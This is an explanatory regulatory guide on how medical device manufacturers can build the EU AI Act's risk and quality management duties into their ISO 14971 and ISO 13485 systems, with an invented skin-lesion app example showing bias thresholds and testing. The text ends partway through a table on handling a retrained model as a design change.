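# Building the EU AI Act's quality and risk management duties into a medical device manufacturer's existing systems

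## Which rules apply to an AI medical device, and what may be combined

European Union law defines a medical device as a product that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Pacemakers and bandages are devices. Software can also be a device by itself, such as a program that marks suspected tumours on a chest scan. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the MDR) governs medical devices in general, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR) governs in vitro diagnostic devices, which examine body samples such as blood and tissue. A device that is or contains an AI system may also come under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act), the EU's general law on AI systems.

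Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system, and Article 17 requires a quality management system. Device manufacturers already have to run both, so the AI Act lets them meet the new duties within their existing systems. They do not need separate systems for the AI Act, but they still have to add whatever it requires that device law does not.

### What device law already requires

Both device regulations sort products by risk, from class I through IIa and IIb to III under the MDR and from class A to D under the IVDR. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of representatives of all member states, outlined manufacturers' main duties in its guidance on AI devices (MDCG, 2025). Manufacturers must set up a quality management system, which consists of the documented policies, procedures and records they use to make sure their products meet the law. The system must be proportionate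 to the device's class and type, and manufacturers must keep improving it. They must manage risks continuously, before and after sale. They must compile technical documentation, which for software covers the architecture and how the program processes data, and they need clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. Once the device is in use, they must monitor it and report adverse events.

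For most classes of device, a notified body must audit the manufacturer's quality management system and review technical documentation before the device goes on sale. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

The regulations set out what these systems must achieve but leave much of the method open, and two international standards provide more detail. ISO 13485 sets requirements for a device company's quality management system, including how the company controls documents, design and suppliers and handles complaints. ISO 14971 describes a risk management process in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm, reduces the risk, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and revisits that judgement as data come in from real use. The records of this process make up the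 device's risk file.

Neither standard is compulsory. Manufacturers use them largely because the European Commission cited the European editions of both in the EU's Official Journal in 2022, under the MDR and the IVDR. Citation made these editions harmonised standards, so authorities presume that a company that follows them meets the legal requirements they cover. This is called a presumption of conformity. ISO 13485 also helps manufacturers sell outside the EU, since regulators in several other countries rely on it.

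### When a device counts as high-risk AI

Articles 9 and 17 apply only to high-risk AI systems, which face the AI Act's strictest requirements for systems allowed on the market. The duties fall on the "provider", which for a medical device is normally the manufacturer.

For the AI Act to apply, the product must contain an AI system. This is the first item on the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The key element of the legal definition is inference, meaning that the system works out from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A dose calculator that applies one fixed, published formula would normally fall outside this definition.

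Article 6(1) then sets two conditions, and a system is high-risk under that article only if it meets both:

1. The AI system either counts as a medical device in its own right or serves as a safety component inside a device.
2. The device must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party, which under the MDR and IVDR means a notified body.

Stand-alone diagnostic software meets the first condition because it is itself a device. AI inside a larger device may meet it as a safety component, a term that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does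 not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a CT scanner, software that sets the radiation dose would qualify, but software that rearranges the operator's menus presumably would not.

The second condition depends on the device's class. MDCG published a table of outcomes, which comes to this:

| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
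| MDR class I, plain (not sterile, no measuring function, not a reusable surgical instrument) | No | No |
| MDR class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose, such as liposuction equipment), except non-invasive products in class I | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
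| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a health institution makes and uses in-house under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR | No | No |

The two right-hand columns match in every row, so the table shows only whether the second condition is met, assuming the first is. A manufacturer whose class IIb scanner contains AI only for menus should check whether that AI is a safety component before using the table to classify it as high-risk.

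Few AI products will fall in the plain class I row. The MDR's classification rule puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so MDCG expects most AI medical devices to be in class IIa, class B or above. For sterile and measuring devices in class I, the notified body examines only the sterility or the measuring function, yet the AI inside is still classed as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI created an exception for products that need third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, and its main example is radio interference. It is hard to see how sterility or a medical measurement could qualify.

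The in-house row matters to hospitals that build their own AI tools. If a hospital meets the conditions of Article 5(5), it needs no notified body, so its tool fails the second condition. The same algorithm would be high-risk if a company sold it as a class IIa device. MDCG and its AI Act counterpart, the AI Board, evidently had some reservations about this result, since they noted the inherent risks of in-house AI devices and promised further guidance on them.

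Some AI Act rules still apply to a product with a "no" in the table, including the ban on certain AI practices, the transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people, and the duty to support AI literacy among staff. The product could also be high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a plain class I or in-house triage tool could be high-risk.

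A device's class under the MDR or IVDR helps decide whether its AI is high-risk under the AI Act. MDCG states explicitly that high-risk status does not raise the device's class, so a class IIa device with high-risk AI remains in class IIa.

The high-risk rules, including Articles 9 and 17, apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The European Parliament and Council postponed this date from 2 August 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems that are high-risk under Annex III, the rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027. Some products are high-risk under both provisions, such as triage software that is also a class IIa device, and it is unclear which date applies to them. MDCG's view in 2025 was that Article 6(1) alone should prevail. The Digital Omnibus on AI confirmed this for the choice of conformity assessment procedure,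 but its provision on dates contains no such rule. A cautious manufacturer of triage software would plan for December 2027, or at least get advice before relying on the later date.

### What the AI Act permits manufacturers to combine

Three provisions allow integration. The broadest, Article 8(2), gives providers a "choice of integrating" their testing and reporting processes, information and documentation into the documentation and procedures that product law already requires (European Commission, *Article 8*, online edition of the Act as amended to 27 July 2026). It applies to products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, and the AI Act applies directly alongside those laws. The MDR and IVDR are currently in Section A. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) examines a Commission proposal of December 2025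 that would move them to Section B, where the AI Act applies mostly through the product's own law.

Article 8(2) covers only the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These include risk management, which also has its own permission in the European Commission's *Article 9*. Under Article 9(10), everything in the article's first nine paragraphs "may be part of, or combined with" the risk management procedures that other EU law requires. Quality management is outside the scope of Article 8(2), so it needs separate permission, which the European Commission's *Article 17* gives. Providers with quality management duties under sectoral law "may include" the AI Act's list of aspects in the quality management system that law requires.

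All three are options. A company that also sells AI outside medicine might sensibly prefer one AI quality system for all its products, linked to the device system.

None of the three provisions makes compliance with ISO 13485 or ISO 14971 count as compliance with the AI Act. Article 8(2) keeps providers responsible for ensuring that their product is "fully compliant" with all applicable requirements. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that follows the internal governance rules of financial services law has most of its AI Act quality management duty "deemed to be fulfilled". The legislature could have written a similar rule for device manufacturers, but Article 17(3) only permits them to use the same system.

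Complying with ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. Article 40(1), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants the presumption only to the extent that a cited standard covers the Act's requirements. The Commission cited both ISO standards for the purposes of device law. An ISO 13485 certificate is good evidence that a company controls its documents and suppliers, but weak evidence about matters such as how it selected its training data. Similarly, a complete ISO 14971 risk file may contain nothing on discrimination or other harms to fundamental rights.

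Some AI Act requirements may be redundant for devices, because the MDR and IVDR already demand a high level of safety. The Digital Omnibus on AI lets the Commission set aside specific AI Act requirements where product law offers equivalent protection, but it must do so through a formal legal act. A manufacturer cannot set a requirement aside itself by noting "covered by ISO 14971" in a gap analysis.

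It is less clear how far manufacturers may integrate these duties in practice, because Article 8(2) allows integration "as appropriate", which gives them little to plan with. The Commission must publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties apply to devices. It has already set aside a section of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) for ways to minimise the compliance burden.

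### The joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6

Until those guidelines arrive, the most useful official help is MDCG 2025-6, the document that contains the class table. It answers 36 questions on how the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act apply together. MDCG and the AI Board, which also consists of member state representatives, both endorsed it, and the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced it on 19 June 2025. The document is not binding, and a notice at the front states that it does not reflect the Commission's official position and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law bindingly. Still, MDCG addressed it to notified bodies and national authorities as well as manufacturers, so a company that departs from it should expect to explain why.

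To avoid duplicated systems, MDCG "strongly encouraged" manufacturers to use the flexibility of Article 8(2). They may add the AI Act's quality management elements to their existing quality system and its risk management steps to existing procedures, and they should draw up a single set of technical documentation. Like the Act, MDCG requires full compliance with every applicable law. Existing systems will therefore always need additions, which OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), from a consultancy for device companies, sums up as "Integration is not equivalence". MDCG's reason is that the MDR and IVDR address the risks of device software but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

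The guidance also warns that "deployer" in the AI Act and "user" in device law have different meanings, which matters when a company merges its procedures. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, typically the hospital, while a user is anyone who uses the device, including a nurse or a patient. Replacing one word with the other throughout a procedure would assign duties to the wrong people.

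MDCG described its answers as a first set and promised updates, but none seems to have followed. The European Commission's *Guidance* list shows the document without a revision number, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG guidance, in plain English*, which has entries up to November 2026, still marks the June 2025 version as current. Parts of the document are out of date. Wherever it gives 2 August 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties, the correct date is now 2 August 2028.

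MDCG's guidance is now less reliable on devices already on the market. MDCG reasoned that the law applies to each individual unit, so any unit first sold after the start date must comply, even if identical ones had been on sale for years. The European Parliament and Council have since explained, in recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, that the relevant date is when the type and model was first sold, not the individual unit. If a manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit before the start date, it may keep selling the same model without new AI Act obligations or certification until it significantly changes the design. A recital is not an operative rule, but this one is later than the guidance and comes from the legislature, so it should carry more weight.

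Secondary summaries need the same caution. A reference website that reprints MDCG's text introduces it with a list of key points, including that the more specific regulation takes precedence where requirements overlap. This contradicts the text itself, which provides for "simultaneous and complementary application" of both laws. A manufacturer who relied on the summary could conclude that the MDR displaces Article 9 and leave the risk file unchanged.

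## Extending the ISO 14971 risk file to meet Article 9

Article 9 follows much the same sequence as ISO 14971 and also treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A manufacturer with a sound ISO 14971 process already has the framework for Article 9, but its risk file will usually lack an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, tests against thresholds fixed in advance, and explicit attention to minors and other vulnerable groups.

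ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Article 9 names only health, safety and fundamental rights, but the risk file must keep its existing rows on property and the environment to meet ISO 14971.

### Standards that can guide the work

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still drafting the AI Act's own risk management standard, prEN 18228. They released the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May. The German-English edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), lists only the quality management standard as published and the rest as still in development. The quality management standard was published about nine months after its comment period closed. At that pace, prEN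 18228 would appear around August 2027.

The draft is still worth using. Its steps follow ISO 14971 closely, and CEN-CENELEC took the draft's definition of the risk management file from that standard. The draft covers health, safety and fundamental rights in one process, and has a separate clause on testing and an annex on acceptability criteria for rights. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. A companion draft, prEN 18283, covers bias in datasets and algorithm design, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

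In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It adds machine-learning considerations to the clauses of ISO 14971 but no new process or requirements, according to the consultancy NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. It uses ISO 14971's definition of harm, so a manufacturer could follow all of it without assessing risks to fundamental rights.

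### The plan

An ISO 14971 risk management plan assigns responsibilities and sets the criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer needs both for Article 9 and must add criteria for risks to fundamental rights.

The plan is also the natural place for test thresholds. Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose (the European Commission hosts the full text). The article does not define "probabilistic threshold", but a sensible reading is a required rate, such as the minimum share of melanomas an app must detect, ideally with a stated level of statistical confidence.

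The final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2 explains that if a team sets its acceptance criteria late, the test results could influence them. ISO also separates these criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. An app could meet its detection target and still pose an unacceptable risk if the cases it misses are serious enough.

The risk management team may need new members. ISO recommends including people who understand machine-learning development, IT, algorithm testing, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, warns that good data scientists alone are unlikely to provide the competence the law requires. For Article 9, someone on the team should also know discrimination and data protection law.

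### Risk analysis

ISO 14971 already requires the manufacturer to consider the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify hazards and hazardous situations, and estimate the risks. Article 9(2) requires the same and extends the analysis to fundamental rights. For a medical device, the rights most likely to be affected are non-discrimination, if the device works worse for some groups, and privacy, if it stores or transmits patient data.

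MDCG advises manufacturers to keep assessing data bias, system robustness and risks to fundamental rights. Its answer on datasets gives a useful starting list of patient characteristics to check: age, gender, sex, race, ethnicity, location and medical condition.

Bias often belongs in the risk file twice, once as a risk to health and once as a risk to fundamental rights. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) gives the example of unrepresentative training data that lead an algorithm to miss skin cancer on darker skin and so delay treatment. This is a harm to health, so a good ISO 14971 file would already contain it. The rights question is whether one group bears more of the risk than others, which can be a problem even when the risk to each group looks acceptable on its own.

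Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether the system, in view of its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. A provider that labels a skin app for adults only must still consider children, because parents can be expected to photograph a child's mole and Article 9(2) covers foreseeable misuse.

Article 9(3) limits the scope to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. A hospital might use a diagnostic app as a reason to close its dermatology clinic, which would reduce access to care. The manufacturer can do little about that decision, so it could exclude the risk and record why. The risk that doctors trust the app too much stays in scope, because interface design and clear information can reduce it.

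Despite this limit, the ISO 14971 file must cover risks to health that the manufacturer identifies but cannot reduce. The standard requires the manufacturer to estimate each of these risks and weigh it against the benefits.

### Evaluation, control and testing

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer compares each risk with its own criteria, then looks for controls in a fixed order of priority: safe design, protective measures, then safety information and training. Article 9(5) uses almost the same order, but also requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. Existing usability work with nurses or patients will cover part of this, but the deployer is usually the hospital, which may also need instructions on staffing or local checks.

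ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new risks. Article 9(4) widens this check to the interaction between the AI Act's technical requirements. For example, storing more patient images may help a company detect bias but increases the risk to privacy. The company should record in the risk file how it balanced bias detection against privacy.

Testing needs larger changes. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that each control is in place and works. Article 9(6) also requires testing to help identify the right controls and to show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other technical requirements. Testing may take place at any stage of development, but some must be done before the product goes on sale. Real-world testing is optional. A company can often reuse its existing software and clinical tests if it set suitable metrics and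 thresholds before running them.

### Acceptable risk under the two laws

Under the MDR, a risk is acceptable if the benefits to the patient outweigh it and the device still provides a high level of protection. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, to be "judged to be acceptable". It does not mention benefits, and it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible".

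It seems defensible to stop reducing risk at the same point under the MDR and the AI Act, although their literal wording could lead to different results. For example, a developer can nearly always make a skin app miss fewer melanomas by having it flag more lesions, but this leads to more unnecessary biopsies. Under the MDR, the developer stops when the extra biopsies do more harm than the extra detections do good. The AI Act's phrase "technically feasible" sets no such limit, but Article 9(4) seems to support one because it refers to "an appropriate balance" and extra biopsies are themselves a risk to health.

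Commentators mostly think the laws have different aims but do not conflict. Chakraborty and Setty write that the laws are designed to work together, but they think risks such as bias, opacity and interference with rights do not fit traditional frameworks for safety and effectiveness. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Treat AI Act as part of EU ‘regulatory lasagna’ for devices* that the lawyer Erik Vollebregt told a conference that the laws have "really different goals" and that manufacturers must consider AI risk management as well as device risk management.

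In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) found a deeper difference between ISO 14971, which is rooted in product safety, and ISO/IEC 23894, a general AI standard rooted in business risk management. They called the two "not incompatible" but expected ISO 14971, ISO 13485 or both to need revision. They studied AI that inspects devices on a production line. The difference should matter less to a manufacturer that follows prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, because the draft defines risk through the probability and severity of harm and excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face.

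It is harder to decide whether a medical benefit can justify a risk to rights. An app that detects only 80% of melanomas on dark skin may help those patients more than no app would, and so pass the MDR's benefit-risk test even for them. The inequality may still be unacceptable, especially if the manufacturer could have collected more images of dark skin. A cautious manufacturer would record two decisions, one on benefit and risk under the MDR and one on the remaining risk to rights, and give separate reasons for each.

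### Review and information from use

ISO 14971 requires a review before release to confirm that the team carried out the risk management plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that the company has a way to collect information about the device in use. For Article 9, the reviewer should also confirm that someone owns the risks to fundamental rights and that the team set each threshold before running the test it applies to.

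Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to evaluate further risks that emerge from post-market monitoring. ISO 14971 already provides for this, but complaint data rarely show whether a device works worse for one group. The risk file should therefore state which groups the company will track and what result would lead it to reopen the assessment.

### One file or a linked assessment

A manufacturer can record risks to rights in two practical ways. The first is to widen the definition of harm in its procedure so that the existing risk file covers adverse effects on fundamental rights as well as injury and damage. One hazard, such as a lack of training images of dark skin, then has a health row and a rights row, with the same control and test for both. When the model changes, the team has only one file to update. The single process in prEN 18228 is another reason to choose this option.

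The ISO 14971 risk file's weakness is its severity scale. Most device companies grade severity by injury, from negligible to death. A leak of intimate photographs would score as negligible on that scale, as would unequal treatment that injured nobody.

The alternative is a separate rights assessment, linked to the risk file, with its own scale. The scale might cover how many people the problem affects, how serious the consequences are, whether they are reversible, and whether the people affected are vulnerable. Legal staff can own this document, and the ISO 14971 file stays familiar to regulators outside the EU. However, the two documents could become inconsistent, for example if an engineer changes a control in the risk file without knowing that the rights assessment relies on it.

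The official advice does not specify a format. MDCG encourages integration into existing procedures, which either option would allow. The Johner Institute advises that risk management must cover "new goals and new risks" and notes that the goals now include fundamental rights, but its summary of Article 9 does not prescribe a layout.

For most manufacturers, the best choice is probably one risk file with two severity scales. This keeps hazards, controls and tests together without rating a privacy breach on a scale meant for injuries. A company with many AI products or serious privacy risks may have enough material to justify a separate, linked assessment. Both documents should then use the same hazard numbers, and a change to either should trigger a review of the other.

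### An invented example: a skin-lesion app

Suppose a company tests an app that checks photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. All the figures here are invented, as is the assumption that melanoma is equally common in both groups.

| Group | Patients | Melanomas | Missed | Sensitivity (share detected) | Missed cases per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 0.4% |
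| Other patients | 9,000 | 180 | 6 | 96.7% | 0.07% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 95% | 0.1% |

The overall figures look good, but a patient with dark skin is six times as likely as another patient to have a melanoma that the app misses. A risk file with only the 0.1% average would hide this.

The company should record sensitivity as well as missed cases per patient. Suppose melanoma were rarer among patients with dark skin, at 4 cases per 1,000. With the same 80% sensitivity, the app would still miss one in five melanomas on dark skin, but missed cases would fall to about 0.08% of those patients, close to the 0.07% for everyone else.

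Before the first test, the plan set two thresholds: at least 90% sensitivity in each group, and a gap of no more than 5 percentage points between groups. The risk file then contains two rows for the same hazard, which appear here as columns:

| Field | Health row | Rights row |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Lower sensitivity on dark skin, because the training data contain few such images | Same hazard, same number |
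| Hazardous situation | The app rates a melanoma as harmless and the patient delays seeing a doctor | Patients with dark skin get a less reliable result than others |
| Harm | Later treatment, possibly death | Discrimination |
| Severity | Highest grade on the injury scale | High on the rights scale: grave and often irreversible |
| Threshold | At least 90% sensitivity in each group | Gap of at most 5 points |
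| First test | 80% on dark skin: fail | Gap of 16.7 points: fail |
| Control | Collect more images of melanoma on dark skin and retrain | Same control |
| Re-test on new cases | 1 of 20 missed, 95%: pass | Gap of 1.7 points, with the other group unchanged: pass |

The re-test meets both thresholds, but 20 cases are weak evidence. If retraining had left sensitivity at 80%, the app would still have about a 7% chance of missing at most one of the 20 melanomas.

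The company can calculate how many cases it needs with a formula that Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe for validating inspection methods. If the test allows no misses, the number of cases is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the required confidence and R is the required reliability, here the sensitivity. To show 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence, the app would have to detect 29 out of 29 melanomas. If the test allows one miss, it needs 46 melanomas.

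The plan should therefore have included a confidence level from the start. The company can correct this by writing a new test plan that sets the number of cases and permitted misses, then testing on fresh images. If it cannot find enough cases before release, it must decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable or whether to restrict the app's intended purpose. A warning in the instructions would be a poor substitute for better data, because Article 9(5) puts reducing risk through design first.

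### Signs of a poor integration

An auditor, or a manager checking the team's work, can find most failures by reading a few rows closely and comparing dates. These are the clearest warning signs:

- The rights column contains "not applicable" in every row. For a device that analyses patient data this is hardly credible, and even a sound exclusion needs a reason.
- Performance appears only as an overall average, or the file lists results by group but sets no threshold for them.
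- The thresholds are newer than the test results, or sit suspiciously close below them.
- The only control for bias is a sentence in the instructions telling users to be aware of it.
- The team cites Article 9(3) to remove a risk to health from the ISO 14971 file.
- The file justifies unequal performance solely by the device's overall medical benefit.
- A separate rights assessment exists, but its hazards have no counterpart in the risk file and nobody has updated it since the last retraining.

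## Extending the ISO 13485 quality system to meet Article 17

The risk management system is one of thirteen aspects that Article 17(1) requires a provider's quality management system to include. A company that works to ISO 13485 will recognise most of the other twelve, because Article 10(9) of the MDR contains a similar list, with some wording almost identical. Article 10(8) of the IVDR contains a similar list for in vitro diagnostics.

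The table compares the thirteen aspects, as the European Commission publishes them, with ISO 13485:2016 and the MDR. "Covered" means the existing procedure needs only small edits. The marks are a judgement about a typical device company, because neither the law nor MDCG provides such a comparison.

| Article 17(1) | ISO 13485 clauses | MDR Article 10(9) | Mark | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
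| (a) Compliance strategy, including modifications | 4.1, 5.4.2, 7.3.9 | (a) | To be extended | AI Act classification and criteria for changes |
| (b) Design, design control and verification | 7.3.2 to 7.3.6 | (g) | Covered | Articles 8 to 15 as design inputs |
| (c) Development, quality control and assurance | 4.1.6, 7.3, 8.2.6 | (g), (m) | To be extended | Control of training code, training runs and model versions |
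| (d) Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | 7.3.6, 7.3.7, 8.2.6 | (f), (g), (m) | To be extended | Scheduled tests after release |
| (e) Standards, and other means where standards fall short | 7.3.3 | (b) | To be extended | The company's own methods for Articles 8 to 15 |
| (f) Data management | None | (f), for clinical data only | New | A procedure for training, validation and testing data |
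| (g) Risk management | 7.1 | (e) | To be extended | Fundamental rights and test thresholds |
| (h) Post-market monitoring | 8.2.1, 8.4, 8.5 | (i) | To be extended | The Article 72 elements |
| (i) Serious incident reports | 8.2.3 | (k) | To be extended | Reports on fundamental rights |
| (j) Communication with authorities and others | 7.2.3 | (j) | Covered | AI Act authorities on the contact list |
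| (k) Record-keeping | 4.2.4, 4.2.5 | None (see Article 10(8)) | To be extended | System logs, dataset versions |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | 6.1 to 6.3, 7.4 | (d) | To be extended | Plans for losing a model, data source or computing supplier |
| (m) Accountability framework | 5.1, 5.5.1 | (c) | To be extended | A named owner for each aspect |

Many rows need work because, according to MDCG, the device quality system covers the whole device, while Article 17 is specifically about the AI system. MDCG therefore expects manufacturers to integrate transparency and human oversight too, although neither is among the thirteen aspects. Manufacturers can add them most easily as design inputs under point (b).

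### The procedures that need the most work

#### Data management

Clause 8.4 of ISO 13485, "Analysis of data", does not belong in row (f), because it concerns complaints, audit results and similar information about quality. A company could comply with it without knowing where its training images came from.

The new procedure should cover each image's path from the clinic to the model, including the company's right to use the image, the criteria for selecting it, who labels it and how they settle disagreements, when staff may exclude it, and how long the company keeps it. It should also prevent images of the same patient from appearing in both the training and the testing data, because otherwise the test results will look better than they are.

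The AI Act and ISO 13485 use "validation" differently. "Validation data" in the AI Act are data for tuning a model during development, while design validation in ISO 13485 confirms that the finished device meets users' needs. A team that files its tuning results as design validation has no independent evidence that the device works.

Checking for bias may require data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved the permission to use such data for this purpose into a new Article 4a of the AI Act. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must restrict access to the data, must not pass them to other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. ISO 13485, however, requires companies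 to keep quality records for at least the lifetime of the device. The procedure should therefore separate the test report from the sensitive data behind it, so that the company can delete the data and still keep the report.

#### Compliance strategy and testing

The MDR strategy already names the device's class and its conformity assessment procedure. For the AI Act, the company adds the reasoning behind the high-risk classification, the start date it is working to, and the criteria for judging changes. Under point (e), it also has to write down how it will meet Articles 8 to 15 until the remaining AI Act standards are ready.

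Device companies test thoroughly before release, but Article 17(1)(d) also covers tests after development and requires the provider to state how often it will run them. A model can perform worse over time even if no one changes it, for example when clinics buy new cameras. A quarterly test on recent images would be a reasonable start for the skin-lesion app.

#### Supplier agreements

A device manufacturer that buys its AI from another company must meet Article 17 itself if the AI is a safety component and goes on sale with the device under the manufacturer's name, because Article 25(3) then makes the manufacturer the provider.

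Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 25*). The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. ISO 13485 already requires supplier controls, and its clause 7.4.2 provides for agreements that suppliers will give notice of changes. For a bought image model, the company should add terms covering the origin of the training data, known weaknesses, access for testing, and notice before the supplier withdraws a version.

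The duty in Article 25(4) does not apply to tools and components that third parties make public under a free and open-source licence. This exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, even open ones, so a company that downloads such a model may find nobody willing to sign an agreement. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but the company shouldn't wait for them. Since July 2026, breaches of Article 25(4) have been punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

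#### Accountability

ISO 13485 requires top management to define responsibilities, and the MDR requires a person responsible for regulatory compliance. Neither rule guarantees that anyone is responsible for the training data or the risks to fundamental rights. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, devotes about seven pages of its *Quality management system guideline* to accountability, compared with one or two each for communication, documentation and resources.

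A one-page matrix is probably enough for most companies. It lists the thirteen aspects, the role that owns each and the manager who can stop a release. The data owner should not be the person whose deadline depends on using the data.

### Post-market monitoring and incident reports

The European Commission's *Article 72* lets device manufacturers integrate AI Act monitoring into their existing post-market system and plan, provided that this achieves an equivalent level of protection. The work could go in this order:

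1. Keep the MDR post-market surveillance plan as the base and state that it also serves as the Article 72 plan.
2. Add data that show whether the AI still meets Articles 8 to 15. For the skin-lesion app, these might be sensitivity by skin tone and how often doctors overrule the result.
3. List other AI systems that interact with the device. MDCG calls this the major change in monitoring. A phone camera that uses AI to smooth skin could remove the very detail the app needs.
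4. Arrange for hospitals to send the data. Deployers must monitor the system, but they will not send biopsy results unless the manufacturer asks for them.
5. Copy in the results that the risk file lists as reasons to reopen the assessment, and add those that will start corrective action.
6. Compare the plan with the Commission's template, due by 2 September 2027.

MDCG 2025-6 still says a binding template is due in February 2026. The European Parliament and Council have since replaced the binding template with guidance, and their recital calls the template voluntary. Yet Article 72(4) describes integration as "using the template". A company that merges its post-market monitoring plans would be wise to follow the template, or at least add a cross-reference table.

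Incident reporting involves less duplication because Article 73(10) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 73*) limits the Act's reports for medical devices to incidents that breach EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. Manufacturers report injuries and deaths only under the MDR or IVDR, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains in its account of the Commission's draft guidance.

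Suppose the app rates a melanoma as harmless and a patient with dark skin starts treatment six months late. The company reports this under the MDR. If its investigation finds that the app misses far more melanomas on dark skin, its lawyers must judge whether this infringes EU anti-discrimination law. If it does, the company must send a second report to the authority that the member state has chosen for this purpose. The second report is required only if a legal obligation has been breached, so a risk to rights in the risk file can become real without being reportable.

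The deadline for reporting a serious incident is normally 15 days from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. It is two days for a widespread infringement, which a biased app sold in several countries might cause. According to Taylor Wessing, the draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours to inform the provider. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that the Commission considers even an indirect causal link sufficient to trigger reporting.

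Most complaint forms cover only whether the event injured someone or could have done so. They also need a question about whether it involved discrimination or a breach of privacy, and a way to send the complaint to legal staff if the answer is yes.

### One set of technical documentation

A manufacturer may keep a separate quality system for AI, but it must still combine its technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires "a single set of technical documentation" containing everything needed under both the AI Act and device law.

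The single set of technical documentation can contain several documents. The simplest method is to keep the MDR structure and add an index that shows where each item in Annex IV of the AI Act appears. New documents will usually cover the main design choices for the model, the computing resources, the datasets, human oversight and any planned changes. The post-market monitoring plan also belongs in the set.

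Each performance figure should be recorded in only one place. If the clinical evaluation and the AI test report each state a sensitivity figure, someone will eventually update only one of them.

### A retrained model as a design change

The skin-lesion company in the risk file example retrained its model before release. Suppose instead the app is already on sale when the company collects more images of dark skin and retrains the model. The model's architecture and the app's intended purpose stay the same.

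| Step | Procedure | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Open the change and link it to the hazard number | Design changes (7.3.9) | Head of development |
| Release the new dataset, with its sources, labels and patient groups | Data management | Dataset owner |
| Check the labelling contractor and the supplier of any bought model | Purchasing (7.4) | Supplier quality manager |
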